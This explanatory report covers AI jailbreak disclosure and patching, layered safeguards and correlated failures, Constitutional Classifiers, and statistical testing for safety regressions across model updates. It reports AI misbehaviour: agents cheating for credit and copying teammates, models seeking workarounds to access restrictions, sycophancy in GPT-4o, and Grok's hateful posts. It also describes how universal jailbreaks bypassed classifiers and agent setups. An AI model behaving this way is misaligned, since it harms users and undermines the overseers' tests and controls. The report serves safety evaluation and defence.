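On June 12, after learning of the report, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, the order barred all foreign nationals, including those working for Anthropic in the United States, from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic disagreed with the decision and described the problem as a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" in a statement quoted in ITPro's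 *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems*.

Anthropic then tested whether the jailbreak gave an attacker anything new. It reported that less capable models, including its Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models. On the later scale, these results would probably put the capability gain at zero and the jailbreak at level 0.

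Anthropic still trained a new classifier against the technique, although this caused more false alarms. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence. According to Anthropic, testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

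Anthropic judged its own case, which weakens this account. It ran the comparison with weaker models, drafted the scale on which the jailbreak looks harmless, and relayed the testers' opinion. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, object to any developer grading jailbreaks of its own models, because admitting a serious one hurts its reputation. Gleave says in The Cognitive Revolution that his organization reported the same kind of output to two developers, and one treated it as a top priority while the other said it wasn't on the roadmap.

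The government lifted the controls after the new classifier was in place, so its decision doesn't show whether it had come to agree with Anthropic about the original jailbreak. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", which doesn't answer that question either. CAISI's view of the old safeguards is better evidence for Anthropic's position, though it would be stronger if CAISI had published it. Anthropic's comparison names the other models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat it.

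Two weeks after Fable 5 returned, FAR.AI tested it and found no universal jailbreak, but jailbroke two rival models for under $300. The government had earlier restricted Fable 5, the model that did best in these tests. The restriction and the results don't necessarily conflict, because Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, so a serious jailbreak of it could help attackers more than a jailbreak of Grok 4.5. Officials who looked only at attack cost would have acted against the wrong company, but looking only at potential severity could lead them to suspend a model over a jailbreak that helps nobody.

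### Whether a jailbreak can be patched

Software buyers expect flaws, and they judge a company partly by how it handles reports of them and how quickly it releases a patch. Since 1988, the CERT/CC coordination center has taken reports of vulnerabilities, worked with the affected companies on fixes and then published advisories. Barton-Cooper and Gleave explain that researchers traditionally kept a flaw secret for a few months so that the company could fix it, and then published.

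Jailbreaks can be quicker to fix than ordinary software flaws because a company that runs its own model can change it for all users at once, whereas some hospitals take over a year to install a software patch. Anthropic took less than three weeks to fix Fable 5, though it was under the pressure of a shutdown.

Blocking a jailbreak is a less complete repair than fixing a software bug. A programmer can usually find the faulty lines and remove them, but a developer who blocks a jailbreak trains a model or a classifier to recognize a technique, which is closer to updating a spam filter. Even if Anthropic's new classifier blocks 99% of attempts to use Amazon's technique, an attacker has a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 independent tries. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. For a more serious jailbreak, a 99% block rate might be too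 low to call the problem fixed.

Attackers can also change the technique slightly. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the jailbreaks that UK AISI found in GPT-5.6 before launch, but Penligent reports that UK AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI made several updates after the six-hour jailbreak, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

Developers disagree on how much a repair can achieve. Google has argued that a disclosure program isn't the right solution for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. OpenAI's results give them some support. *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The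 comparison favors Astra because OpenAI aims its fixed jailbreak tests at earlier models. But half of the prompts in those tests came from an attacking program that wasn't used in Astra's training, so Astra seems to have learned to resist more than a list of known jailbreaks.

So a jailbreak can be patched only in a weaker sense than a software bug can. To show that a patch worked, a developer would have to report how often the original technique and reworded versions of it still succeed, and how many more harmless requests the patch blocks.

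A short repair time can also mean that the company hears about few jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programs. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with partly redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports about weapons, but researchers have to sign agreements that forbid them to publish without consent, even after a fix. Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no such agreement, but it doesn't pay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to receive reports, grade them and publish the time to fix for each model. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which does this kind of testing, so he has an interest in the outcome, but CERT/CC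 shows the arrangement can work.

### A standard that combines the three

A combined standard could first require that a model withstand the known attacks in FAR.AI's Minimal Standard. It could then require that the more severe a jailbreak is, the more effort it takes attackers to achieve and the faster the developer fixes it.

| Severity of the jailbreak | Least expert time to find one | Longest time from report to verified repair |
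|---|---|---|
| Low | No minimum | 90 days |
| Medium | 8 hours | 30 days |
| High | 80 hours | 7 days |
| Critical | 800 hours | 1 day |

An outside body would attack the model, assign the severity level and check the repair. It would also have to regrade old jailbreaks from time to time, because the capability a jailbreak adds beyond public tools shrinks as those tools improve.

The three measures together determine how much harm gets through:

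harmful answers per year = jailbreaks found per year × days each one works × harmful uses per day

Suppose attackers spend 8,000 hours a year looking for high-severity jailbreaks and need 80 hours to find each one, so they find 100 a year. Each jailbreak works for ten days before the developer learns of it and for seven more before the developer fixes it, and people use it for harm five times a day. The next table shows what happens if the developer improves one thing at a time.

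| Change | Calculation | Harmful answers per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 × 17 × 5 | 8,500 |
| Repair in 1 day instead of 7 | 100 × 11 × 5 | 5,500 |
| Hear of each jailbreak after 1 day instead of 10 | 100 × 8 × 5 | 4,000 |
| Raise the effort to 800 hours | 10 × 17 × 5 | 850 |

Faster repairs have a limited effect in this example because the jailbreak has already been in use for ten days when repair begins. Good reporting channels and monitoring would help more, and making jailbreaks harder to find would help the most. The calculation assumes that every jailbreak is equally hard to find. If each repair also blocks similar techniques, the next jailbreak will be harder to find, and repairs will help more than the table shows.

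Even this may be too lenient for critical jailbreaks. If attackers spend 8,000 hours a year, equivalent to about four people working full time, they will find fewer than one a year on average only if each takes more than 8,000 hours. Gleave estimates that the best-defended models take weeks to jailbreak. If that means four working weeks, it is 160 hours, or one fiftieth of the time required.

Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fail the first requirement. GPT-5.6 Sol meets it but would probably fail the requirement for high-severity jailbreaks, because UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for it within hours, and the jailbroken model seemed to do as well as before on public tests of offensive hacking. Fable 5 also meets the first requirement, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak for it by the time Anthropic restored it. Placing it higher in the table would require an independent team to report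 how many hours it spent trying to find one.

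## Whether adding safeguards multiplies reliability

A developer whose model can't meet a strict target alone can put more safeguards around it. For example, the model might refuse most dangerous requests, one safety classifier might screen the requests, and another might screen the answers. Suppose that each of these three safeguards misses 1% of dangerous requests. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the same request is

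0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Each safeguard has two nines, and together they have six. This would also save a lot of testing. By the rule of three, 300 clean tests support a miss rate below 1%, so 900 tests of the separate safeguards would seem to establish what would otherwise take three million tests of the whole system.

### Common causes

The multiplication is correct only if a request that gets past one safeguard is no more likely than any other to get past the next. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause defeats several safeguards at once. Suppose that 10% of each safeguard's misses come from one common cause, such as a language that none of the three handles well. Then 0.1% of dangerous requests get past all three for that reason, and each safeguard misses another 0.9% independently:

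chance that all three miss ≈ 0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001

The system misses about one request in 1,000, a thousand times as many as the multiplication predicted.

| Number of safeguards | Requests missed if independent | Requests missed if 10% of misses have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

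The second safeguard is still well worth having, but the third adds little and the fourth almost nothing. Three safeguards would miss no more than two requests in a million only if the common cause accounted for at most 1 in 10,000 of each safeguard's misses.

Safeguards can also fail together without sharing a specific flaw, because some requests are harder to judge than others. Suppose that 5% of dangerous requests are hard, and that each of three safeguards independently misses 20% of the hard ones and none of the rest. Each safeguard misses 1% of dangerous requests overall, but 1 in 2,500 gets past all three (0.05 × 0.2³).

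These rates apply to requests that arrive by chance. An attacker who discovers the common cause can get past all three safeguards every time.

### Programs written separately

Software engineers once hoped to multiply reliability in a similar way through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, the system runs every version, and the majority decides the output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and had to pass 200 trial cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases.

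Six programs never failed, and 23 succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 cases. They did so on 1,255, including two cases on which eight programs failed. The students had worked separately, but some had made the same mistakes. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

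*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. Two or more of the 48 programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the failing programs made the same mistake about the smallest circle around three points, even when agents from different companies had written them in different programming languages.

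Voting still cut failures by a factor of about three. Single programs failed 387 times per million cases on average, and majority votes of three programs failed 131 times. If the failures had been independent, the average trio would have failed only about 0.3 times per million, a reduction by a factor of more than 1,000.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent when the required failure rate is extremely low. Safeguards for language models have the same problem. Showing that three safeguards all miss the same request only once in a million takes about as many tests as testing the whole system directly, and the 900 tests of the separate safeguards can't replace those tests.

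### Errors that different models share

Using models from different companies as safeguards doesn't fully solve this problem, because those models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement might come from mistakes in the answer key, since accurate models would tend to agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

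Two studies from 2026 found similar overlap on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

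On 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. A safety system could take advantage of this by blocking an answer whenever any checker flags it, but it would then also block every safe answer that any checker flagged by mistake.

Mixing models helps somewhat. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Majority votes of three or five programs achieved about 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. The figure was below 30% when all the programs came from one model, and reached 69% for the least correlated pair of models with five programs. Stronger models shared fewer failures with other models, the opposite of the pattern in the multiple-choice questions. A developer should therefore measure how much failures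 overlap between the particular models it plans to combine.

None of these four studies tested refusals. But in Gray Swan's prompt-injection competition, many attacks that worked against one company's model also worked against others, so different models' safety failures probably overlap too.

### Approval from several checkers

Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, propose a way to use checkers that often make mistakes. One model writes an answer, and n checkers vote on it. If at least k approve, the user gets the answer. Otherwise the model writes a new one and the checkers vote again. If each checker approves a certain answer with probability a, that answer passes with probability

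P(pass) = sum from i = k to n of C(n, i) × aⁱ × (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i checkers out of n.

They tested this on sycophancy with a single algebra problem. GPT-4o-mini solved the problem, and a scripted user then insisted on a wrong answer. Without checkers, the model's final answer was wrong in 62 of 100 runs. The checkers were copies of the same model. Each approved wrong answers 20.6% of the time and correct ones 72.9% of the time. If an answer needs three approvals out of six, the formula gives wrong answers a 10.6% chance of passing and correct answers a 95.0% chance. Out of 1,000 proposed answers:

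- wrong answers that pass: 620 × 0.106 ≈ 66
- correct answers that pass: 380 × 0.950 = 361
- failure rate: 66/(66 + 361) ≈ 15.5%

In the experiment, 15.6% of the accepted answers were wrong, and each accepted answer cost 6.6 times as much as an unchecked one. (The paper gives the threshold as four approvals, but its predictions and its number of rejected answers fit three.)

The checkers saw only the problem and the final answer, so they couldn't be misled by the user's insistence, as the first model had been. This removed one shared cause of error, even though every checker was a copy of the model it was checking.

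Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially as spending on checkers rises, provided that the answer checkers approve most often, of all those the model might give, is safe. By the more cautious of their two estimates, each tenfold reduction in failures adds about ten times the price of an unchecked answer, so a failure rate of one in a trillion would cost about 109 times that price. This figure is extrapolated from 100 sampled answers to one problem, a sample that could easily have missed a rare, persuasive wrong answer. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee the condition when there are so many possible answers.

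If the checkers make the same mistakes, adding more can make the system worse. Suppose the model gives a correct answer 38% of the time, an ordinary wrong answer 61.9% of the time, and an unusually persuasive wrong answer 0.1% of the time. Each checker approves these answers with probabilities of 73%, 21% and 95%, respectively, and the system requires unanimous approval.

| Checkers, all of whom must approve | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
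|---|---|
| None | 62% |
| 5 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 3.5% |
| 20 | 34% |
| 30 | 88% |

The first few checkers remove the ordinary wrong answers. After that, each additional checker rejects more of the correct answers than of the persuasive wrong ones. If the system instead required approval from half the checkers, the failure rate would level off at about 0.26% as more checkers were added.

### Constitutional Classifiers

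Anthropic published detailed measurements of one layered system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers put one classifier on users' messages and another on the model's answers, and trained both on examples generated from written rules about what to allow. They compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, hoping that each covers the holes in the others.

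Anthropic's 2025 announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers*, reports a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added. Because Anthropic tested the whole system, the 4.4% already accounts for any tendency of the model and the classifiers to miss the same prompts. The classifiers made failures about 20 times rarer, which adds about 1.3 nines of reliability.

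People then searched for universal jailbreaks, which in these tests were single methods that got detailed answers to every forbidden question (eight or ten, depending on the test). The later tests also counted high-risk vulnerabilities, attacks that worked on at least six of eight questions.

| Version | Testing effort | What testers found |
|---|---|---|
| Early prototype | Over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
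| Public demonstration, February 2025 | About 3,700 hours | One universal jailbreak |
| First-generation design, later tests | 695,000 attempts | 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, four of them universal |
| Successor, reported in January 2026 | About 1,700 hours, 198,000 attempts | One high-risk vulnerability, not universal |

The later versions didn't match the prototype's clean record, partly because the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Each of the two classifiers in the first-generation design judged only one side of the conversation, so both could miss the same exchange if it was harmful only when read as a whole.

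*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which has a classifier that reads both sides of the conversation and a probe. The probe is a detector that reads the guarded model's internal activity and uses very little compute. Errors were more independent between the probe and a classifier than between two classifiers, and combining the probe with a classifier blocked more attacks. Here, a safeguard that works in a different way seems to add more protection than a second one of the same kind.

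Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the successor cut the added compute from 23.7% to about 1% and refusals of harmless requests from 0.38% to 0.05%.

The evidence that the successor is harder to break is weaker than the table suggests. If testers found high-risk vulnerabilities at the same rate as in the first design, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, with a 12% chance of producing one or none. The results also depend on who tests the system. Participants in Anthropic's reward program found no universal jailbreak for an intermediate version, but experts outside the program did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

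In February 2026, UK AISI reported that one automated method had found universal jailbreaks for both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. If the same method can defeat both, putting one classifier behind the other may add much less protection than multiplying their miss rates would suggest.

### Failures that spread between agents

Failures can also cluster because one causes another. When agents on a team can see one another's results, an agent that cheats to get credit for a task might lead its teammates to do the same. Suppose that 2% of agents cheat when they work alone, but 40% cheat after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

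This would be a bigger problem for a forecast than a common cause would, because a common cause makes failures cluster without changing their average number, whereas here the failure rate rises. Tests of single agents would predict about five cheaters among 250, but there would be about 100 if all 250 saw a cheat accepted. A developer who plans to run agents in teams should therefore measure the failure rate in teams, including some in which one agent has already cheated.

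## Keeping a verdict valid when the model is updated

A measured failure rate is evidence about one version of a system, and companies replace versions often. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness alone in the first year after its launch in ChatGPT. Each could have changed how often the model refused, misled or flattered its users. Zhao cites a 2023 study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou that found substantial differences between versions of ChatGPT tested only months apart.

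### What can change a reliable behavior

Developers shape a model by rewarding some answers over others, so a new reward or a new batch of training data can unintentionally change other behavior. Customers can also change a model's behavior if the developer lets them fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples made it comply with most harmful requests, and that even harmless examples could weaken its refusals. A refusal rate measured on the developer's model therefore doesn't apply to a customer's fine-tuned copy.

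Behavior can also change while the model's weights stay the same. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 on its own with GPT-5.5 inside two chemistry agents, ChemToolAgent and CACTUS, which give the model tools and instructions. It tests both setups with an attack that rewrites its prompt after each refusal. On its own, the model refused 80% of the time, and the attack success rate was 2%. Inside the agents, it refused 6% and 8% of the time, and the attack success rate was 60% in both.

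A model's safety behavior can also depend on how it is accessed. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), researchers asked models to rate the reliability of a pseudo-scientific claim about human populations. One model refused in all 15 runs through one interface, but the same version gave the claim a score of 25 every time through the developer's API.

A new safety classifier can change the rates of both missed attacks and false alarms. When Claude Fable 5 returned in July 2026, its new classifier protected better against one bypass but raised more false alarms for programmers.

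### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The feedback change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they also reward agreement. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and describes no test of the update without the new reward, so the ratings are a likely but unproven cause of the update's sycophancy.

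The update went through four kinds of check before release.

| Check | Result | Why it didn't stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of math, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | None of the release tests tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests that could block a launch | No block | They mostly covered direct harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | It measured approval, which flattery can raise |
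| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the behavior "felt" slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction |

Some of the experts worried about a change in tone and style, but they hadn't named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had to decide whether such an impression should outweigh good numbers. It released the update and later called this "the wrong call". The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked, and a larger one would have had the same flaw, because it measured user approval, which the update had trained the model to win.

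By Sunday, April 27, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, reproduces the company's first explanation, from April 29, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

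OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with personality, deception or hallucination block a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced more test sets, including one for emotional reliance (unhealthy dependence on the chatbot). The company's reports on GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 have no section on sycophancy, so readers can't use them to check whether it has become rarer.

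### Grok's instructions in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI changed Grok's published instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, a separate software change restored some old instructions. On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

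Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. Staff noticed the offensive replies on the morning of July 8 and traced them by removing instructions to see what changed. They blamed instructions not to fear offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone of the post, and to keep the exchange engaging. They said these led Grok to echo whatever views a thread already contained, including hate speech. The change had been live for 16 hours when xAI disabled the replies.

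xAI's explanation leaves out the weekend's edit, whereas The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* attributes the posts to the instruction to be "politically incorrect". Both could have contributed, since the two sets of instructions pushed in a similar direction. Either way, a few sentences of text were enough to break the behavior, and xAI learned of it from Grok's public posts. Editing instructions is quick and cheap, so a company may be tempted to skip the tests it would run on a new model.

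### Regressions that developers report

OpenAI publishes the scores of old and new models side by side, which makes its regressions easy to find. The figures below come from its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025, covering GPT-5.2) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). They are failure rates on deliberately hard tests, so they don't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use.

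| New version | Test | Previous version's failure rate | New version's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | Emotional reliance | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant, December 2025 | Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, December 2025 | Answering about a missing image, strict output format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Extremism | 0.0% | 7.5% |
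| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Known prompt injections | 0.2% | 3.7% |

The missing-image result shows how improving one behavior can damage another. Testers removed the images from a set of questions and counted how often the model answered anyway. Some prompts required a particular format, such as a single integer, and GPT-5.2 Thinking followed that requirement instead of saying that the image was missing. When the format was looser, the failure rate rose less, from 34.1% in the earlier version to 54%. Meanwhile, the rate of deceptive answers in real traffic fell from 7.7% to 1.6%. Judging whether the new version is more honest requires both results.

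An update can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. Applied Scientific found that Youden's J, its combined score for refusing risky biology requests and answering harmless ones, was 65% lower for Claude Opus 4.7 than for earlier versions of Opus. The newer model was no better at spotting risky requests, so the drop must have come from refusing more harmless ones.

### Comparing two versions

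A developer can check for regressions with a procedure like this one:

1. Before seeing any results, set a maximum failure rate for the new version and a maximum rise over the old one.
2. Prepare a frozen set of prompts that stays the same at every release, and a fresh set written after training has ended.
3. Run both versions on all the prompts, with the same settings and the same grader.
4. Compare the results prompt by prompt.
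5. Release the new version to a small share of users and measure its failures as well as its popularity.
6. Keep the old version ready to run, and decide in advance which results would bring it back.

The third step requires running the old version again, even if the developer already has scores for it. OpenAI warns in its GPT-6 Astra report that scores from past reports are generally not comparable with the newest ones, because its policies, graders and test sets change. Recorded failures also tend to overstate how often the old version fails on those prompts. Suppose a tester collects prompts that the old version failed once, but that it fails only half the time when rerun. A new version that behaves identically will fail about half of them, so the failure rate will seem to have halved unless the tester reruns the old version and sees the same drop.

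The fourth step makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose both versions answer the same 11,000 prompts:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 10,975 | 14 |
| Old version fails | 3 | 8 |

The old version fails on 11 prompts and the new one on 22. If these counts came from two separate sets of prompts, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time, which most statisticians would consider inconclusive. But both versions were tested on the same prompts, so we can use McNemar's test, the standard method for paired results. It uses only the 17 prompts on which the versions differ, of which the new version fails 14 and the old version 3. If the update had changed nothing, these prompts should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur only 1.3% of the time. The test excludes the eight prompts that both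 versions fail because they provide no evidence about the update's effect.

OpenAI ran paired tests of GPT-5.5's behavior as a coding agent by having it and GPT-5.4 Thinking continue real internal coding sessions from the same points. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often, for example by acting when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of this was minor, and the rate of serious misbehavior was 0.01% in both versions.

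A missing test result can make an updated version look less safe than the old one. *Enmo Safety* (2026) describes an automated system that proposes changes to the instructions around Claude Haiku 4.5 and rejects any that raise the rate of unsafe behavior on a test set. It rejected one proposal because a platform error had deleted a result. The old version had one failure in 90 items and the new one had one in 89, which the system counted as a rise. The researchers then changed the rule to compare only items that both versions had completed.

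With about 90 items, that system can detect an extra failure or two but will almost never detect a rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. A rule that allows no increase in failures also rejects many harmless updates, because the new version will often fail once more by chance.

### How many tests a comparison needs

Testers usually want at most a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and an 80% chance of detecting a change of a stated size. Statisticians call the second figure the power of the test. For independent tests, the number needed per version is about

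n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the old failure rate and p₂ the new one. The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%:

- (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.84
- 0.001 × 0.999 + 0.002 × 0.998 = 0.002995
- (0.002 − 0.001)² = 0.000001
- n = 7.84 × 0.002995 / 0.000001 ≈ 23,500

With 23,500 tests, the old version should fail about 23.5 times and the new one about 47 times. The difference of 23.5 is 2.8 times its typical random variation, as the formula requires.

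| Rise in failure rate | Independent tests per version |
|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1,100 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.1% to 0.15% | 78,000 |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 235,000 |

Pairing reduces the number of prompts needed if the two versions tend to fail on the same ones. If the new version repeats three quarters of the old one's failures, about 12,000 prompts are enough to detect the rise from 0.1% to 0.2%. A large company could run either number of tests. But detecting a doubling of the strictest refusal rate derived earlier, 2.7 × 10⁻⁸, would take about 870 million independent tests per version.

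A finding of "no statistically significant regression" may mean only that the test was too small to detect one. With 1,000 prompts per version, if the failure rate doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, the developer would expect about one failure from the old version and two from the new one. A stricter release rule requires results that exclude a rise larger than a stated maximum. If the true rate stays at 0.1%, a developer needs about 12,400 independent tests per version for an 80% chance of excluding a rise to 0.2% with 95% confidence. Under this rule, a developer who runs too few tests will usually fail to get approval instead of getting it by default.

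The rule also needs a fixed reference point, because small permitted rises can add up. If each release may add 0.05 percentage points, ten releases can take a failure rate from 0.1% to 0.6% without breaking the rule. OpenAI's emotional-reliance scores have drifted in this way. The Instant model's failure rate was 1.4% in the October 2025 version of GPT-5, 5.5% in GPT-5.1 and 6.2% in GPT-5.2. The last step added only 0.7 percentage points, but GPT-5.2 failed more than four times as often as the October version. It was still a large improvement on the August version, which failed 31.2% of the time. A maximum failure rate that applies to every release avoids arguments about which earlier version to compare against.

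Staged release adds evidence from real users, but it detects rare failures slowly. Only about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a trial would need 47 million messages per version to collect 23,500 such messages. OpenAI says its early measurements from user trials of GPT-5.1 had wide error bars because the trials were fairly small and bad answers in sensitive situations were extremely rare.

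These trials can still correct a misleading laboratory result. GPT-5.1 Thinking regressed slightly on the hard test of emotional reliance but improved in the user trial, with high statistical confidence. The hard test uses very long conversations in which an older model has already behaved badly, and few real conversations are like that. A developer who cares about both typical and vulnerable users would have to investigate why the results differ rather than pick the better one.

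### False alarms

A developer who tests many behaviors at once will find apparent changes even if nothing has changed. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

About half of these false alarms will look like improvements. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 gets a limit of 0.25%. Detecting the rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would then take about 44,700 tests per version for each behavior, almost twice as many as without the correction. Retesting a behavior on fresh prompts after its first alarm usually takes fewer tests, and it works because a chance result will seldom occur twice.

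OpenAI's programming model GPT-5.2-Codex scored lower than its predecessor in eight of 12 safety categories, higher in three and the same in one. This is only weak evidence of a general decline. If the categories were independent and nothing had changed, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as eight to three about 23% of the time.

Graders also cause false alarms. GPT-5.5's failure rate on hateful content appeared to rise from 5.7% to 13.2%, but OpenAI found that the grader had penalized the model for translating hateful text at a user's request, which OpenAI's rules allow. GPT-5.2 Instant's apparent regression on jailbreaks was partly real and partly due to grading errors.

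A developer who looks for grading errors only when a score drops biases the comparison in favor of the new version, because they correct errors that lower its score and leave in those that raise it. Reviewers should therefore check a sample of answers from both versions, including answers that passed, without knowing which version produced them.

### How a frozen test set loses value

A frozen set makes releases comparable, but once the developer trains on it, it no longer measures how the model behaves on other prompts. Suppose the old version fails on 20 of 1,000 frozen prompts, and the next version, trained on those 20, passes all 1,000. By the rule of three, its failure rate seems to be below 0.3%. If the model has learned only those 20 answers, it will still fail on about 2% of new prompts of the same kind, and only the fresh set will show this.

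GPT-5.2 Instant's failure rate on one prompt injection test fell from 42.5% to 0.3%. OpenAI explains that this test and a second one came from the same data it had used for training, so they don't show how the model would handle new attacks.

A test set can become less reliable with repeated use even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a developer produces ten candidate versions that all have a true failure rate of 2%, tests each on the same 1,000 prompts and releases the one with the best score. If the failures vary at random, the winner will show a failure rate of about 1.3%, although it is no better than the rest. The developer can get an unbiased estimate by testing the winner again on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

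Fresh tests avoid both problems. OpenAI built two of its tests for GPT-6 Astra after the model's training ended. In one, an agent runs into a warning or an access restriction during office work and fails if it looks for a workaround. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Astra can't have trained on that test, so the improvement is better evidence of a general change than a similar gain on an old test would be.

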